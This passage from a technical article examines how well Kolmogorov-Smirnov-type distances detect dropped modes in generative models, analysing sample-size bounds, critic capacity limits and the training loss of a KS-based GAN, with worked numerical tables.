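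Adding up the bounds for k ordered values shows that total variation is at most (k − 1) times the KS distance. On a five-star rating scale the factor is four, so a small KS distance still limits how much the whole distribution can differ. With 1,000 values the factor is 999, which makes the bound almost useless for a KS distance of the same size.

### Regions that follow the model

The generalised KS distance does better at this, because its regions can skip over the gaps between modes. Let D now be the generalised distance, and let Γ be the highest-density region that holds a share 1 − η of Q's mass. P and Q differ by at most D on Γ, so P(Γ) is at least 1 − η − D, and

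$$P(\text{outside }\Gamma)\le \eta+D.$$

For example, if D is 0.02, at most 7 per cent of the real data can lie outside the region that holds 95 per cent of the model's output. As η falls to zero, Γ grows to include everywhere Q has density. The dropped modes lie outside Γ, so D is at least their combined mass, μ. If we count points instead of measuring volume, the generalised distance for the 1,000 points is 0.5.

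Falkiewicz and colleagues base their claim about mode dropping on the fact that the distance compares, at every level, how well each distribution covers the other's high-density regions. But the bound requires the true regions of Q. If a neural network supplies the regions and none of them separates the missing mode from the rest, the computed distance can be much smaller than μ.

The generalised distance is also less sensitive to a mode that is underweighted in Q but not missing. Suppose P consists of two round Gaussian bumps in the plane, far apart and equally likely, and Q gives them weights of 60 and 40 per cent. The regions of P are pairs of equal discs, one around each centre, and each pair has the same mass under Q as under P. The regions of Q begin as a single disc around the larger bump. The gap is largest just before a second disc appears, when the first disc contains a third of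 the larger bump's mass. That disc has mass 0.2 under Q and 0.167 under P, a gap of about 0.033.

The generalised distance is therefore 0.033, although total variation and the halfspace distance are both 0.10. If the smaller bump holds only 10 per cent of Q's mass, the generalised distance is 0.36 and the other two are 0.40. If Q omits the bump, all three are 0.5.

### One missing mode under every distance

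Suppose P gives the points 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and Q gives them 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The last column of the table shows the results when Q instead gives the middle point 0.01 and splits the rest equally between the other two.

| Distance | Middle point dropped | Middle point given 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KS and halfspace | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Generalised KS | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.09 |
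| Wasserstein-1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Energy distance | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| Jensen-Shannon, in nats | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| KL(P‖Q), in nats | infinite | 0.144 |
| KL(Q‖P), in nats | 0.105 | 0.071 |

The ordinary KS distance is half the missing mass because Q has moved half of that mass to the left and half to the right. If Q had moved all of it to the left, the KS distance would be 0.10, and total variation would still be 0.10.

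The rows use different units, so their values are only loosely comparable. If the points were at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the Wasserstein-1 distance would be 0.01, but the KS distances, total variation and the three divergences would stay the same. If a dropped mode of mass μ lies at least r away from everything Q produces, the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least μr. It penalises losing a distant mode much more than losing a nearby one.

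KL(P‖Q) penalises the omission most, which is a reason to prefer maximum likelihood when coverage is the only aim and the model has a density. But the penalty is infinite only when Q gives the middle point a probability of exactly zero. If Q gives it a tenth of its probability under P, the divergence is only 0.144.

Total variation and the generalised KS distance are at least as large as the missing mass, and the ordinary KS distance is at least half of it when the missing region is a single interval. Total variation is never smaller than any of the KS distances, so a small total variation gives all the guarantees above. The ordinary KS distance is easier to estimate, because the distance between a continuous distribution and a finite sample from it shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the total variation between them is always 1.

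A large distance does not prove that a mode is missing. Suppose P has ten equally likely modes. One model drops a mode and spreads that mode's mass among the other nine, while another gives five modes 0.08 each and five modes 0.12 each. Both models have a total variation distance of 0.10 from P.

*PacGAN* (2017) addresses this ambiguity by giving the critic several samples at once, all real or all generated, which makes a completely missing mode easier to detect. For pairs of samples, total variation rises to 0.19 for the model with the missing mode but only to 0.11 for the unbalanced one.

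### How many samples a guarantee needs

Let F_n be the CDF of a sample of n real examples, which at each x is the share of examples at or below x. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz bounded its error in 1956, up to an unspecified constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that the constant can be 2 and that no smaller one works:

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_x|F_n(x)-F_P(x)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

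The inequality holds for every sample size and every distribution on the line. Its bound does not depend on the distribution because the KS distance depends only on the order of the points. An order-preserving transformation can turn any continuous P into a uniform distribution without changing the gaps between the empirical and true distribution functions. New proofs still appear, including the one in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart Inequality* (Le Boudec, 2026).

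Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the error that the sample stays within 95 per cent of the time:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}\approx\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is about 0.014 for 10,000 examples and 0.19 for 50, a realistic number of human judges for one question. With 50 judges, a model that matches the recorded answers perfectly could still miss opinions held by more than a third of the population, if those opinions lie in the middle of the scale.

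The inequality bounds the distance between a sample and its source P, but training measures the distance between the sample and a model Q that may be wrong. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) covers this case. By the triangle inequality, the sample's distance from Q differs from P's distance from Q by at most the sample's distance from P, so the same bound applies to the difference.

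If the model's distribution is also estimated from a sample, its sampling error adds to that of the real data. For 10,000 real and 10,000 generated examples, the two-sample bound gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.023. A generator can produce as many samples as needed, so in practice the number of real examples limits the precision.

Now suppose the target has 1,000 modes with 0.1 per cent of the mass each, and we want to certify that Q has dropped none of them. On the line, one missing mode may raise the KS distance by as little as 0.0005, so the measured distance plus the margin of error must stay below that:

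$$\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}<0.0005\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n>7.4\text{ million}.$$

This assumes a measured distance of zero, but even a perfect model averages about 0.87/√n, which raises the requirement to roughly 20 million real examples. If a missing mode always raised the distance by its full mass, as it does for the generalised distance with known regions, 5 million would be enough.

Falkiewicz and colleagues trained on 50,000 images of single digits. A sample of that size has a margin of about 0.006, which is small enough to confirm that a model covers ten digits that each make up 10 per cent of the data, but too large to confirm that it covers 1,000 modes that each make up 0.1 per cent.

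A rare mode is easier to certify at the end of a scale than in the middle. The inequality gives one bound for every threshold, so the bound has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the sample CDF is noisiest. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart inequality* (2024) gives a local version that is tighter in the tails. At a fixed threshold with 0.1 per cent of the mass below it, the standard error for 50,000 examples is only 0.00014.

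Counting modes directly takes far fewer samples. The Stacked MNIST test in *PacGAN* uses a trained classifier to assign 26,000 generated images to the 1,000 modes. If the generator produced every mode equally often, about 9,900 images would have a 95 per cent chance of including them all.

The count is easy to compute because the classifier already encodes where the modes are and the count checks only whether each one appears. A mode with a tenth of its proper share would still appear 2.6 times on average among 26,000 images, so it would usually count as covered. The KS certificate does not require a list of modes, which is useful when the modes are unknown.

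When the data have many dimensions, the same inequality applies to the scores of a single critic. The critic maps each point to one number, and its nested regions are the sets of points with scores up to some threshold. If the critic is fixed before the sample is drawn, the margin is still 1.36/√n in any dimension.

Training breaks this condition because it chooses the critic to separate the samples at hand. One remedy is to evaluate the trained critic on fresh data. Another is to use a bound that holds for every critic in a class at once. For halfspaces in d dimensions, Gerber and colleagues use a standard result that the expected error with n examples is at most a constant times √(d/n). To keep this bound the same, images with 784 pixels need 784 times as many examples as one-dimensional data.

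Fresh data corrects the estimate for one critic, but it cannot show a difference that does not appear in that critic's scores. For example, Q may be missing a mode to which the critic gives the same scores as the modes that remain.

### What a small critic cannot detect

If a distance is easy to estimate from samples, a model can make it small by memorising samples. Suppose a model memorises 10,000 real one-dimensional examples and returns one of them at random. By the inequality above, its KS distance from the target is below 0.014 with 95 per cent probability. If the target has a million equally likely modes, this model covers at most 1 per cent of them.

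Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved the same for neural critics. Take all critics with N adjustable weights and outputs between 0 and 1, and a model that has memorised m real examples. There is a constant C such that, if

$$m\ge \frac{C\,N\log(N/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then with high probability no critic in the class has average scores on P and on the model that differ by more than ε. (The full statement also includes, inside the logarithm, how quickly the critic's output changes with its weights.)

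The proof uses a finite list of critics to stand in for the whole class, since critics with nearly equal weights give nearly equal scores. The logarithm of the list's length grows roughly in proportion to N. The chance that any one listed critic's average over the m examples is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially in mε². Once mε² is large compared with N log(N/ε), all the averages are probably accurate at the same time.

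For a critic with a million weights and ε = 0.1, the ratio N/ε² is 100 million, before the constant and the logarithm. The theorem therefore does not imply that such a critic would fail to detect a generator that produces only a handful of images. The result still matters because the number of modes may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, so even 100 million images could miss nearly all of them. Arora and colleagues pointed out that more real data does not remove the critic's limit, which comes from the number of weights. Their result shows that a collapsed distribution can go undetected, but not that training will produce one.

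Stronger distances have the opposite problem. Arora and colleagues considered a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate. Its draws have length close to 1 and are usually about √2 apart, so a new draw is far from every point in a sample that isn't exponentially large in d. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the Gaussian and such a sample is at least 1.1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, log 2. By either measure, a perfect generator would look bad and one that had memorised the training set would look excellent.

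Zhang and colleagues called this the trade-off between discrimination and generalisation. Enlarging the class of critics never reduces the distance and can reveal more differences, but the distance then takes more samples to estimate. They showed that even a very small class can be enough to establish that P and Q are equal when the distance is exactly zero. On a bounded region, if each individual neuron with a suitable nonlinearity has the same average under P and Q, then so does every weighted sum of neurons. Such sums can approximate any continuous function, so P and Q must be equal.

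The guarantee is much weaker when the distance is small but positive. Approximating a complicated function may take a sum of neurons with very large weights, which multiply the small differences in each neuron's average between the two distributions. The ratio between a standard distance and the one based on single neurons can therefore be arbitrarily large. Trained models never reach a distance of exactly zero, so the result for zero does not guarantee that they cover every mode.

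### Critics matched to the generator

A critic does not have to detect every possible difference, only those that its generator can produce. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, used this to escape the trade-off. For a given class of generators, they looked for a class of critics F whose distance d_F stays small only when the Wasserstein-1 distance does:

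$$W_1(P,Q)^a\;\lesssim\; d_F(P,Q)\;\lesssim\; W_1(P,Q)\qquad\text{for every } Q \text{ in the class},$$

with a between 1 and 2. The sign ≲ leaves out constants. If the critics are also few enough for d_F to be estimated from a moderate sample, the measured distance is informative about coverage. A memorised training set is no longer a counterexample, provided that the generators in the class cannot memorise.

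For Gaussians with bounded means and covariances, single neurons are enough as critics, but the distance they give can be smaller than the Wasserstein-1 distance by a factor of about √d, where d is the dimension. In 100 dimensions, it may be only a tenth as large.

Generators that are invertible neural networks are more interesting, since they can have exponentially many modes. Running such a network backwards recovers the noise behind each sample, and from that the density of the sample. The function log p(x) − log q(x) is then roughly a neural network itself, with one more layer than the generator. Used as a critic, it gives

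$$\mathbb E_{P}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]-\mathbb E_{Q}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

This sum includes the direction of the KL divergence that penalises missing modes most. Bai and colleagues used the sum to derive the bound above with a = 2, so if the critics' distance is small enough, most of the modes must be present. But the square weakens the bound. Ignoring constants, a critic distance of 0.01 allows a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.1.

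The main results of Bai and colleagues assume that the generator class contains the target, which nobody can check for photographs. Invertible networks also spread their output over the whole space, whereas images probably lie near a thin surface within it. A further theorem uses a modified distance to cover some generators whose output lies on such a surface. Bai and colleagues conjectured that the lack of diversity in practice may come from poor optimisation rather than from too few samples. They noted that a well-trained critic can often still distinguish a GAN's output from real data, which means the distance is not as small as the theory requires.

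Making the critic somewhat larger than the generator is not enough in general. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves this under the standard cryptographic assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist. These are simple functions that expand a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. A function that expands 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so it misses almost all of them.

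A neural network with a constant number of layers can compute such a function. Chen and colleagues showed that its output can stay a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target while no critic of polynomial size detects a meaningful difference. This holds even if the critics are much deeper than the generator and have unlimited data. When they built one of these generators and trained a neural network to tell its output from uniform noise, the network failed. The result does not apply to the invertible networks because of their special structure, and a guarantee for general generators would need some comparable restriction.

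### Halfspaces and smooth densities

Gerber and colleagues restricted the distributions instead of matching the critic to the generator. They proved that if P and Q have smooth densities on a ball of radius 1, the halfspace distance controls total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\; C\cdot \mathrm{HS}(P,Q)^{\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d+1}}.$$

Here β measures smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives whose average size stays bounded), and C depends on β, d and that bound. The total variation distance is at least the mass of any dropped mode, so a small enough halfspace distance rules out dropping a mode of a given mass.

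Smoothness helps because halfspaces are poor at detecting fine detail. Let Δ be the difference between the two densities, and split it into waves of different frequencies ω, with amplitudes Δ̂(ω). A halfspace averages over a large area, so rapid waves nearly cancel within it. The energy distance, which is an average over halfspaces, makes this exact: up to a constant,

$$\mathcal E^2(P,Q)=\int \frac{|\hat\Delta(\omega)|^2}{\|\omega\|^{d+1}}\,d\omega.$$

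High frequencies therefore have very little weight. Smoothness compensates by limiting how much of Δ can sit at high frequencies, since it bounds the quantity S² = ∫‖ω‖^{2β}|Δ̂(ω)|²dω. Cutting the frequencies at some value R gives

$$\int|\hat\Delta(\omega)|^2\,d\omega\;\le\; R^{\,d+1}\,\mathcal E^2+R^{-2\beta}S^2.$$

Choosing R to make the two terms equal bounds the square root of the left-hand side by a multiple of 𝓔 raised to the power 2β/(2β + d + 1). On a bounded region this square root controls total variation, and the energy distance is at most a constant times the halfspace distance, which gives the theorem. (The published proof uses Hölder's inequality instead of a cut and arrives at the same exponent.)

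The exponent becomes very small in high dimensions. The table shows the halfspace distance the theorem requires at d = 100 to bring total variation down to 0.1, with all constants set to 1. The last column is the number of samples n for which √(d/n) equals that distance.

| Smoothness β | Exponent | Halfspace distance required | Samples, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 3 × 10⁻⁵² | 10¹⁰⁵ |
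| 2 | 0.038 | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 0.165 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 50 | 0.498 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |

In one dimension with β = 1, the exponent is 0.5 and a distance of 0.01 is enough. In 100 dimensions with β = 2, the same distance only limits total variation to 0.84, so the model could still miss most of the target.

The exponent cannot be improved, because Gerber and colleagues constructed pairs of smooth densities that differ by a fine ripple and come within a logarithmic factor of the bound. This weakness is mainly due to the difficulty of estimating a density in many dimensions, which affects every method. The best possible error in total variation shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), and choosing the smooth density closest to the sample in halfspace distance achieves n^(−β/(2β+d+1)). At d = 100 and β = 2, halving the error takes 2^52 times as many samples with the best method and 2^52.5 times as many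 with halfspace distance.

For mixtures of Gaussians, the theorem gives a nearly linear bound. Total variation is at most a constant times the halfspace distance times a logarithm raised to the power (d + 1)/2. But at d = 100 and a total variation of 0.1, the logarithmic factor exceeds 10²⁰. The bound also covers only mixtures whose components have standard deviation 1 and centres in a ball of radius 1, so a mixture of two equally likely components always has a single peak.

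The guarantee doesn't require smoothness when the target has a finite number of outcomes, such as the possible answers to a question. Gerber and colleagues represented k outcomes as well-separated points in a space of about log k dimensions, and showed that total variation is then at most a constant times √k·(log k)^(1/4) times the energy distance. For 1,000 outcomes, √k·(log k)^(1/4) is about 51, while the corresponding factor for the KS distance on an ordered scale is 999.

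## How a Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN is trained

The generalised KS distance compares P and Q on the highest-density regions of both. Nobody knows those regions for a set of images, so Falkiewicz and colleagues let a critic network supply substitutes. The critic c gives each sample a score, and its regions are the sets of samples that score at or below a threshold λ:

$$\Gamma_c(\lambda)=\{x: c(x)\le\lambda\}.$$

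Low scores should correspond to high density, whereas the critic in the original GAN gives real samples high values. The regions Γ_c(λ) are nested and easy to measure. The mass that P gives to Γ_c(λ) is the share of real samples that score at most λ, and the mass that Q gives to it is the share of generated samples that do.

The definition requires two families of regions, one for P and one for Q. The method trains one critic instead of two, using c for P and −c for Q, but this changes which distance the generator minimises.

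### The critic's update

The critic's loss comes from energy-based models, which turn a score into a density:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{-c(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{-c(x)}\,dx.$$

Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood means lowering the scores of real samples and raising the scores of samples drawn from p_c itself. Drawing from p_c is slow, so Falkiewicz and colleagues follow earlier work that lets a generator stand in for it. They then do the same for a second energy-based model, which has score −c and should fit Q, with real data as the stand-in. Half of each objective adds up to

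$$L_c=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[c(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[c(x)],$$

and the critic's weights change so as to raise it. Apart from the sign convention, this is the loss of a Wasserstein GAN's critic.

Without some limit the critic could raise L_c forever by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. The algorithm therefore subtracts β times a gradient penalty,

$$R_c=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\|\nabla c(x)\|^2+\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\|\nabla c(x)\|^2,$$

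with β = 1 in the main experiments. The penalty comes from Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, who applied it to real samples only. They took it from score matching, a way of fitting an energy-based model without computing Z. The full score-matching objective also contains second derivatives of c, which are expensive for a deep network, so they kept only the squared slope. What remains no longer fits a density by itself, since a completely flat critic minimises it.

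In one dimension we can work out what the penalised critic would learn if it could take any shape. Integration by parts turns L_c into the integral of (F_P − F_Q)c′, where F_P and F_Q are the CDFs of the data. The quantity to maximise at each point x is then (F_P − F_Q)c′ − β(p + q)c′², a quadratic in the slope c′, and its maximum lies at

$$c'(x)=\frac{F_P(x)-F_Q(x)}{2\beta\,\big(p(x)+q(x)\big)}.$$

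The ideal critic rises where F_P exceeds F_Q, falls where F_P is below F_Q, and is flat when Q equals P. It therefore describes how the two distributions differ rather than where either is dense.

Falkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their critic does not become a density model. If e^(−c) were proportional to the density of P and e^c to the density of Q, P and Q could be equal only if both were uniform. They also note that training evaluates the critic only on real and generated samples, so the critic can take any value elsewhere.

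### One generator step by hand

The generator's update starts from a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones. The critic scores both, and each score in turn serves as the threshold λ. The loss has two terms:

$$L_g=\max_\lambda\big|Q(c\le\lambda)-P(c\le\lambda)\big|+\max_\lambda\big|Q(c\ge\lambda)-P(c\ge\lambda)\big|,$$

where Q(c ≤ λ) is short for the share of generated samples that score at most λ. The second term comes from the critic −c, because −c(x) ≤ −λ means the same as c(x) ≥ λ.

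Suppose the real samples score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the generated ones 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1.

| Threshold λ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, at or below λ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Generated, at or below λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
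| Real, at or above λ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Generated, at or above λ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each term is 0.5, so the loss is 1. Three quarters of the real samples score 0.4 or less, but only a quarter of the generated ones do, so the generator should lower the scores of some of its samples to 0.4 or less.

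Lowering the score of 0.6 to 0.59 changes no count, so the gradient of the loss as written is zero. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by computing the loss with the step function and the gradient with a different function. Falkiewicz and colleagues do not specify that function for the GAN. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, used the "hard tanh", a ramp with slope 1 within one unit of the threshold and slope 0 elsewhere.

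With that ramp and the thresholds held fixed, all four generated scores are close enough to both 0.4 and 0.6 to receive a gradient. Each score gets 1/4 from each of the two terms, for a total of 1/2. The chain rule carries this gradient back through the critic to the sample and then to the generator's weights. If the update lowers every generated score by 0.25, the new scores are −0.05, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.85. The largest gap is now 0.25, and the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

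Every generated score received the same gradient here, including the 0.2 that was already below the threshold. When the ramp is wide enough to cover the whole batch, the update therefore has the same direction as in a Wasserstein GAN, which lowers the average score of the generated samples. If the generator overshoots, so that too many of its samples score below the threshold with the largest gap, the sign flips and the update raises their scores, whereas a Wasserstein generator would keep lowering them. A narrower ramp would move only the samples closest to the threshold. The loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but the gradient does, because the ramp has a fixed width.

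### Both terms measure the same gap

The last row of gaps in the table is the upper one shifted one place to the right. This holds for any batch. The samples that score at least λ are all the samples except those that score below λ, so

$$\big|Q(c\ge\lambda)-P(c\ge\lambda)\big|=\big|Q(c<\lambda)-P(c<\lambda)\big|.$$

The share below one threshold is the share at or below the previous threshold, and at the top of the scale both shares are 1. The two terms therefore run through the same gaps and have the same maximum. Writing c(P) and c(Q) for the distributions of the scores,

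$$L_g=2\,\mathrm{KS}\big(c(P),c(Q)\big).$$

The generator minimises a loss equal to twice the ordinary one-dimensional KS distance between two sets of scores. The second term of this loss was meant to add the highest-density regions of Q, but it adds the complements of the regions that the first term already compares.

In the half-normal example, Q produces only the positive half of a standard normal P. The critic c(x) = |x| is ideal in terms of density, because its regions are exactly the highest-density regions of P. But P and Q assign the same probability to each of those regions, so both terms are zero even though the generalised distance is 0.5. That value comes from the regions of Q, which are not regions of either c or −c.

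Training would move the critic away from this state. For these two distributions, F_P lies above F_Q at every point, so the ideal critic derived above increases along the whole line. Its scores therefore keep the points in their usual order, and the KS distance between the scores is the ordinary KS distance of 0.5, which fully reflects the missing half. A critic that distinguishes P from Q is more useful to this generator than one that has learned P's density perfectly, even though the loss was derived for learning the density.

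The score distance can also exceed the generalised KS distance. The best possible critic orders samples by the ratio q(x)/p(x), and the gap at the threshold where this ratio is 1 equals total variation, which no critic can exceed. In the example of two Gaussian bumps with weights of 60 and 40 per cent, such a critic would give each term a value of 0.10, three times the generalised distance of 0.033. The generator therefore minimises a distance between zero and total variation, and where it falls in that range depends on the critic's training.

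The critic maximises a difference in averages while the generator minimises a difference in CDFs, so results about a single min-max objective do not automatically apply. Training the two networks on different objectives is not unusual in practice. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) argues that the common generator losses are not divergences, and that a generator can learn from a loss quite different from its critic's.

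### What the two theorems require

Theorem 1 of Falkiewicz and colleagues restates Polonik's result. It says that the generalised distance is zero exactly when P = Q, on two assumptions:

- The class of regions contains every highest-density region of P and of Q.
- At each level α, the smallest region in the class with mass α is unique, for P and for Q.

They consider the second assumption met by construction. This is true within one nested family, where the first region to reach mass α is also the smallest. But the combined class contains the regions of both c and −c, and choosing the smallest there would require comparing volumes. The algorithm uses all the regions without making that comparison.

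A single critic often cannot meet the first assumption, which they describe as almost as hard as learning the target. Any two regions of c are nested, as are any two regions of −c. A region of c and a region of −c either have no point in common or together cover the whole space. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The interval from −1 to 1 is a highest-density region of P, and the interval from 0 to 2 is one of Q. These intervals overlap, but neither contains the other and together they do not cover the whole line, so no critic, however large or well trained, can have both among its regions.

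Theorem 2 relaxes the first assumption by allowing the regions to be wrong on some set E, as long as P and Q give the same mass to every subset of E. If E has mass r, the distance then only needs to be checked at levels up to 1 − r. Falkiewicz and colleagues use this theorem to conclude that their distance still provides sufficient conditions for P = Q, despite the compromises in the critic.

The theorem does deal with one of the compromises. The critic's values are arbitrary where neither P nor Q has any mass, but this does no harm because P and Q agree trivially there. On the rest of E, however, the theorem assumes that P and Q already agree, which is what training is supposed to achieve. If Q has dropped a mode, P and Q disagree on it, so the mode cannot belong to E and the theorem requires correct regions there. Falkiewicz and colleagues give no argument that a critic shared between P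 and Q produces such regions.

The argument that leads from energy-based models back to the KS distance has a similar gap. Training an energy-based model with a stand-in sampler requires the sampler to stay close to p_c. The paper proposes to measure that closeness by the generalised KS distance between Q and p_c, then replaces samples from p_c with real data, so the distance measured is between Q and P. The replacement is accurate if the energy-based model already matches P, but the paper concedes that this critic never will.

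### Whether an imperfect critic is good enough

According to Falkiewicz and colleagues, the main advantage of their method is that the KS distance is worth minimising whatever the critic has learned, because it is still a pseudo-metric even with the wrong regions. A Wasserstein critic, by contrast, gives the Wasserstein distance only at its optimum.

The premise is correct for a fixed critic, which compares every pair of distributions on the same regions, so the triangle inequality holds. The loss is also zero when Q = P, so the target is always one of the distributions that minimize it, whereas the generator that minimizes the loss under a fixed Wasserstein critic is a collapsed one.

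The KS loss rules out that kind of collapse. Suppose the real scores have a continuous distribution and the generator always returns the same sample, with score s. Then the gap at s or just below it is at least 0.5, whatever the value of s. A difference of average scores, even in absolute value, would not rule out this collapse, because the generator could bring it to zero by always returning a sample with the average real score.

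Minimising the loss does not necessarily bring Q closer to P, because the loss is a pseudo-metric and can be zero for very different distributions. A constant critic gives zero for every Q, and the critic |x| gives zero when P is a standard normal distribution and Q is the half-normal. In the plane, suppose P is a standard normal distribution and the critic scores each point by its distance from the centre. A generator that produces points only on a single ray, with the right distribution of distances, then has a loss of zero. Collapse to a single point gives a high loss, but the generator can reach zero loss by producing only one point for each score.

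Kumar and colleagues instead train their generator to lower the critic's scores of its own samples and reward it for high entropy, a measure of how widely its outputs spread. They believe the entropy term is important for capturing every mode. The KS loss has no such term. It spreads out the scores but does not encourage variety among samples with equal scores, so that variety depends on the next critic update.

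So the critic does have to be good, and we can say how good. The difference in average scores is the area between the two score CDFs. If all the scores lie within a range of length R, then

$$L_c=\int\big(F_{c(P)}(\lambda)-F_{c(Q)}(\lambda)\big)\,d\lambda\;\le\;R\cdot\mathrm{KS}\big(c(P),c(Q)\big).$$

In the batch above, the averages are 0.65 and 0.425 and the range is 1. The difference of 0.225 is indeed below the KS distance of 0.5. Whenever the critic produces a positive difference in averages, the generator's loss is also positive.

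If P and Q differ, some smooth bounded function f has a higher average under Q than under P. If the critic is tf, where t is a positive number, the gain in L_c is proportional to t and the gradient penalty is proportional to t², so the gain is larger when t is small enough. A critic that can take any shape, trained to its optimum, therefore leaves the generator with zero loss only if Q = P.

This argument, which Falkiewicz and colleagues do not give, proves the guarantee that Theorems 1 and 2 fail to prove, without using density regions. But it requires unlimited capacity and an optimal critic, the same conditions under which Goodfellow and colleagues proved their result for the original GAN. For a critic of limited size, zero loss means only that the scores match, and the generator receives no signal to restore a missing mode until the critic has learned to separate it.

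Training the critic on the gap itself would make total variation its objective, instead of the difference in averages. *Generalizing Coverage Plots for Simulation-Based Inference* uses a related objective, which represents total variation through neural networks to encourage coverage in a generative model.

### An average in place of the maximum

The published algorithm takes the largest gap, but in all their experiments Falkiewicz and colleagues replaced the maximum with a "sample average". This most naturally means the average of the absolute gaps over all thresholds in the batch. In the worked example, this is 0.1875 for each term instead of 0.5. Five of the eight thresholds in each term now contribute to the gradient, instead of only one with the maximum.

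They give no reason for the change, but the 2023 paper made a similar one to stabilise gradient descent. It started from a KS test statistic and trained on the average squared gap instead.

The average is zero only when the maximum is, so the minimum stays where it was. Away from the minimum, the average can be much smaller than the maximum. To see how much smaller, assume that the scores are continuous, and let H be their CDF in an equal mixture of real and generated samples. Let u = H(λ), which runs from 0 to 1, and let D(u) be the signed gap between the two score CDFs at threshold λ. The two CDFs sum to 2u, and neither can fall as u increases, so D changes by at most twice the increase in u.

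If the gap reaches its maximum K at u₀, it cannot disappear at once on either side:

$$|D(u)|\ge K-2|u-u_0|.$$

The right-hand side is a triangle of height K and base K. It fits between 0 and 1, because D is zero at both ends. The average gap A is the area under |D|, which is at least the area of the triangle, K²/2, so

$$K\le\sqrt{2A}.$$

The same bound holds for a batch with equal numbers of real and generated samples and no tied scores. In the worked example, the bound is 0.61 and the actual maximum is 0.5. No tighter bound holds in general, because D can be exactly such a triangle.

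An average of 0.005 therefore allows a KS distance of 0.1. For modes, suppose the critic separates one perfectly, so that its samples occupy an interval of scores that no other samples share, and Q drops it. If the mode has mass μ, then D rises by μ across the interval, for instance from −μ/2 to μ/2. Each of the two peaks brings a triangle of area μ²/8 with it, and an uneven split only adds to the total. Hence A is at least μ²/4, and

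$$\mu\le 2\sqrt A.$$

The table compares how much dropping a mode in the middle of the score range adds to the maximum and to the average. The last column is for the case where Q spreads the lost mass evenly over its other outputs.

| Mass of the dropped mode | Maximum gap, at least | Average gap, at least | Average gap, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
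| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 0.00025 |

With an even spread, the average gap is half the maximum, so little is lost. The low values in the third column occur when the generator's surplus samples score just above and just below the missing mode. This is plausible because a critic that barely distinguishes two kinds of sample will give them similar scores. In that case, the penalty for dropping a mode shrinks with the square of the mode's mass, so rare modes are the least protected.

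The bound is even weaker if the gaps are squared before averaging, as in the 2023 paper. The area under the squared triangle is K³/3, so an average of S guarantees only that K is at most the cube root of 3S.

Sampling noise also matters. Each batch held 512 real and 512 generated samples for the two-dimensional test distributions, 64 of each for colour photographs and 50 of each for handwritten digits. With 50 real and 50 generated samples from identical distributions, and a critic fixed in advance, the average gap is about 0.06 by chance. Dropping one of the ten digits adds less than that, even with an even spread, so no single batch can reveal it. The generator has to learn from a slight tendency in the sign of the gaps over many updates (200,000 for the digits). In each round, the generator's first batch is also the last one the critic trained on, so the critic is not fixed in advance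 and its scores may separate those samples better than new ones.

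## Whether the distance makes training stable

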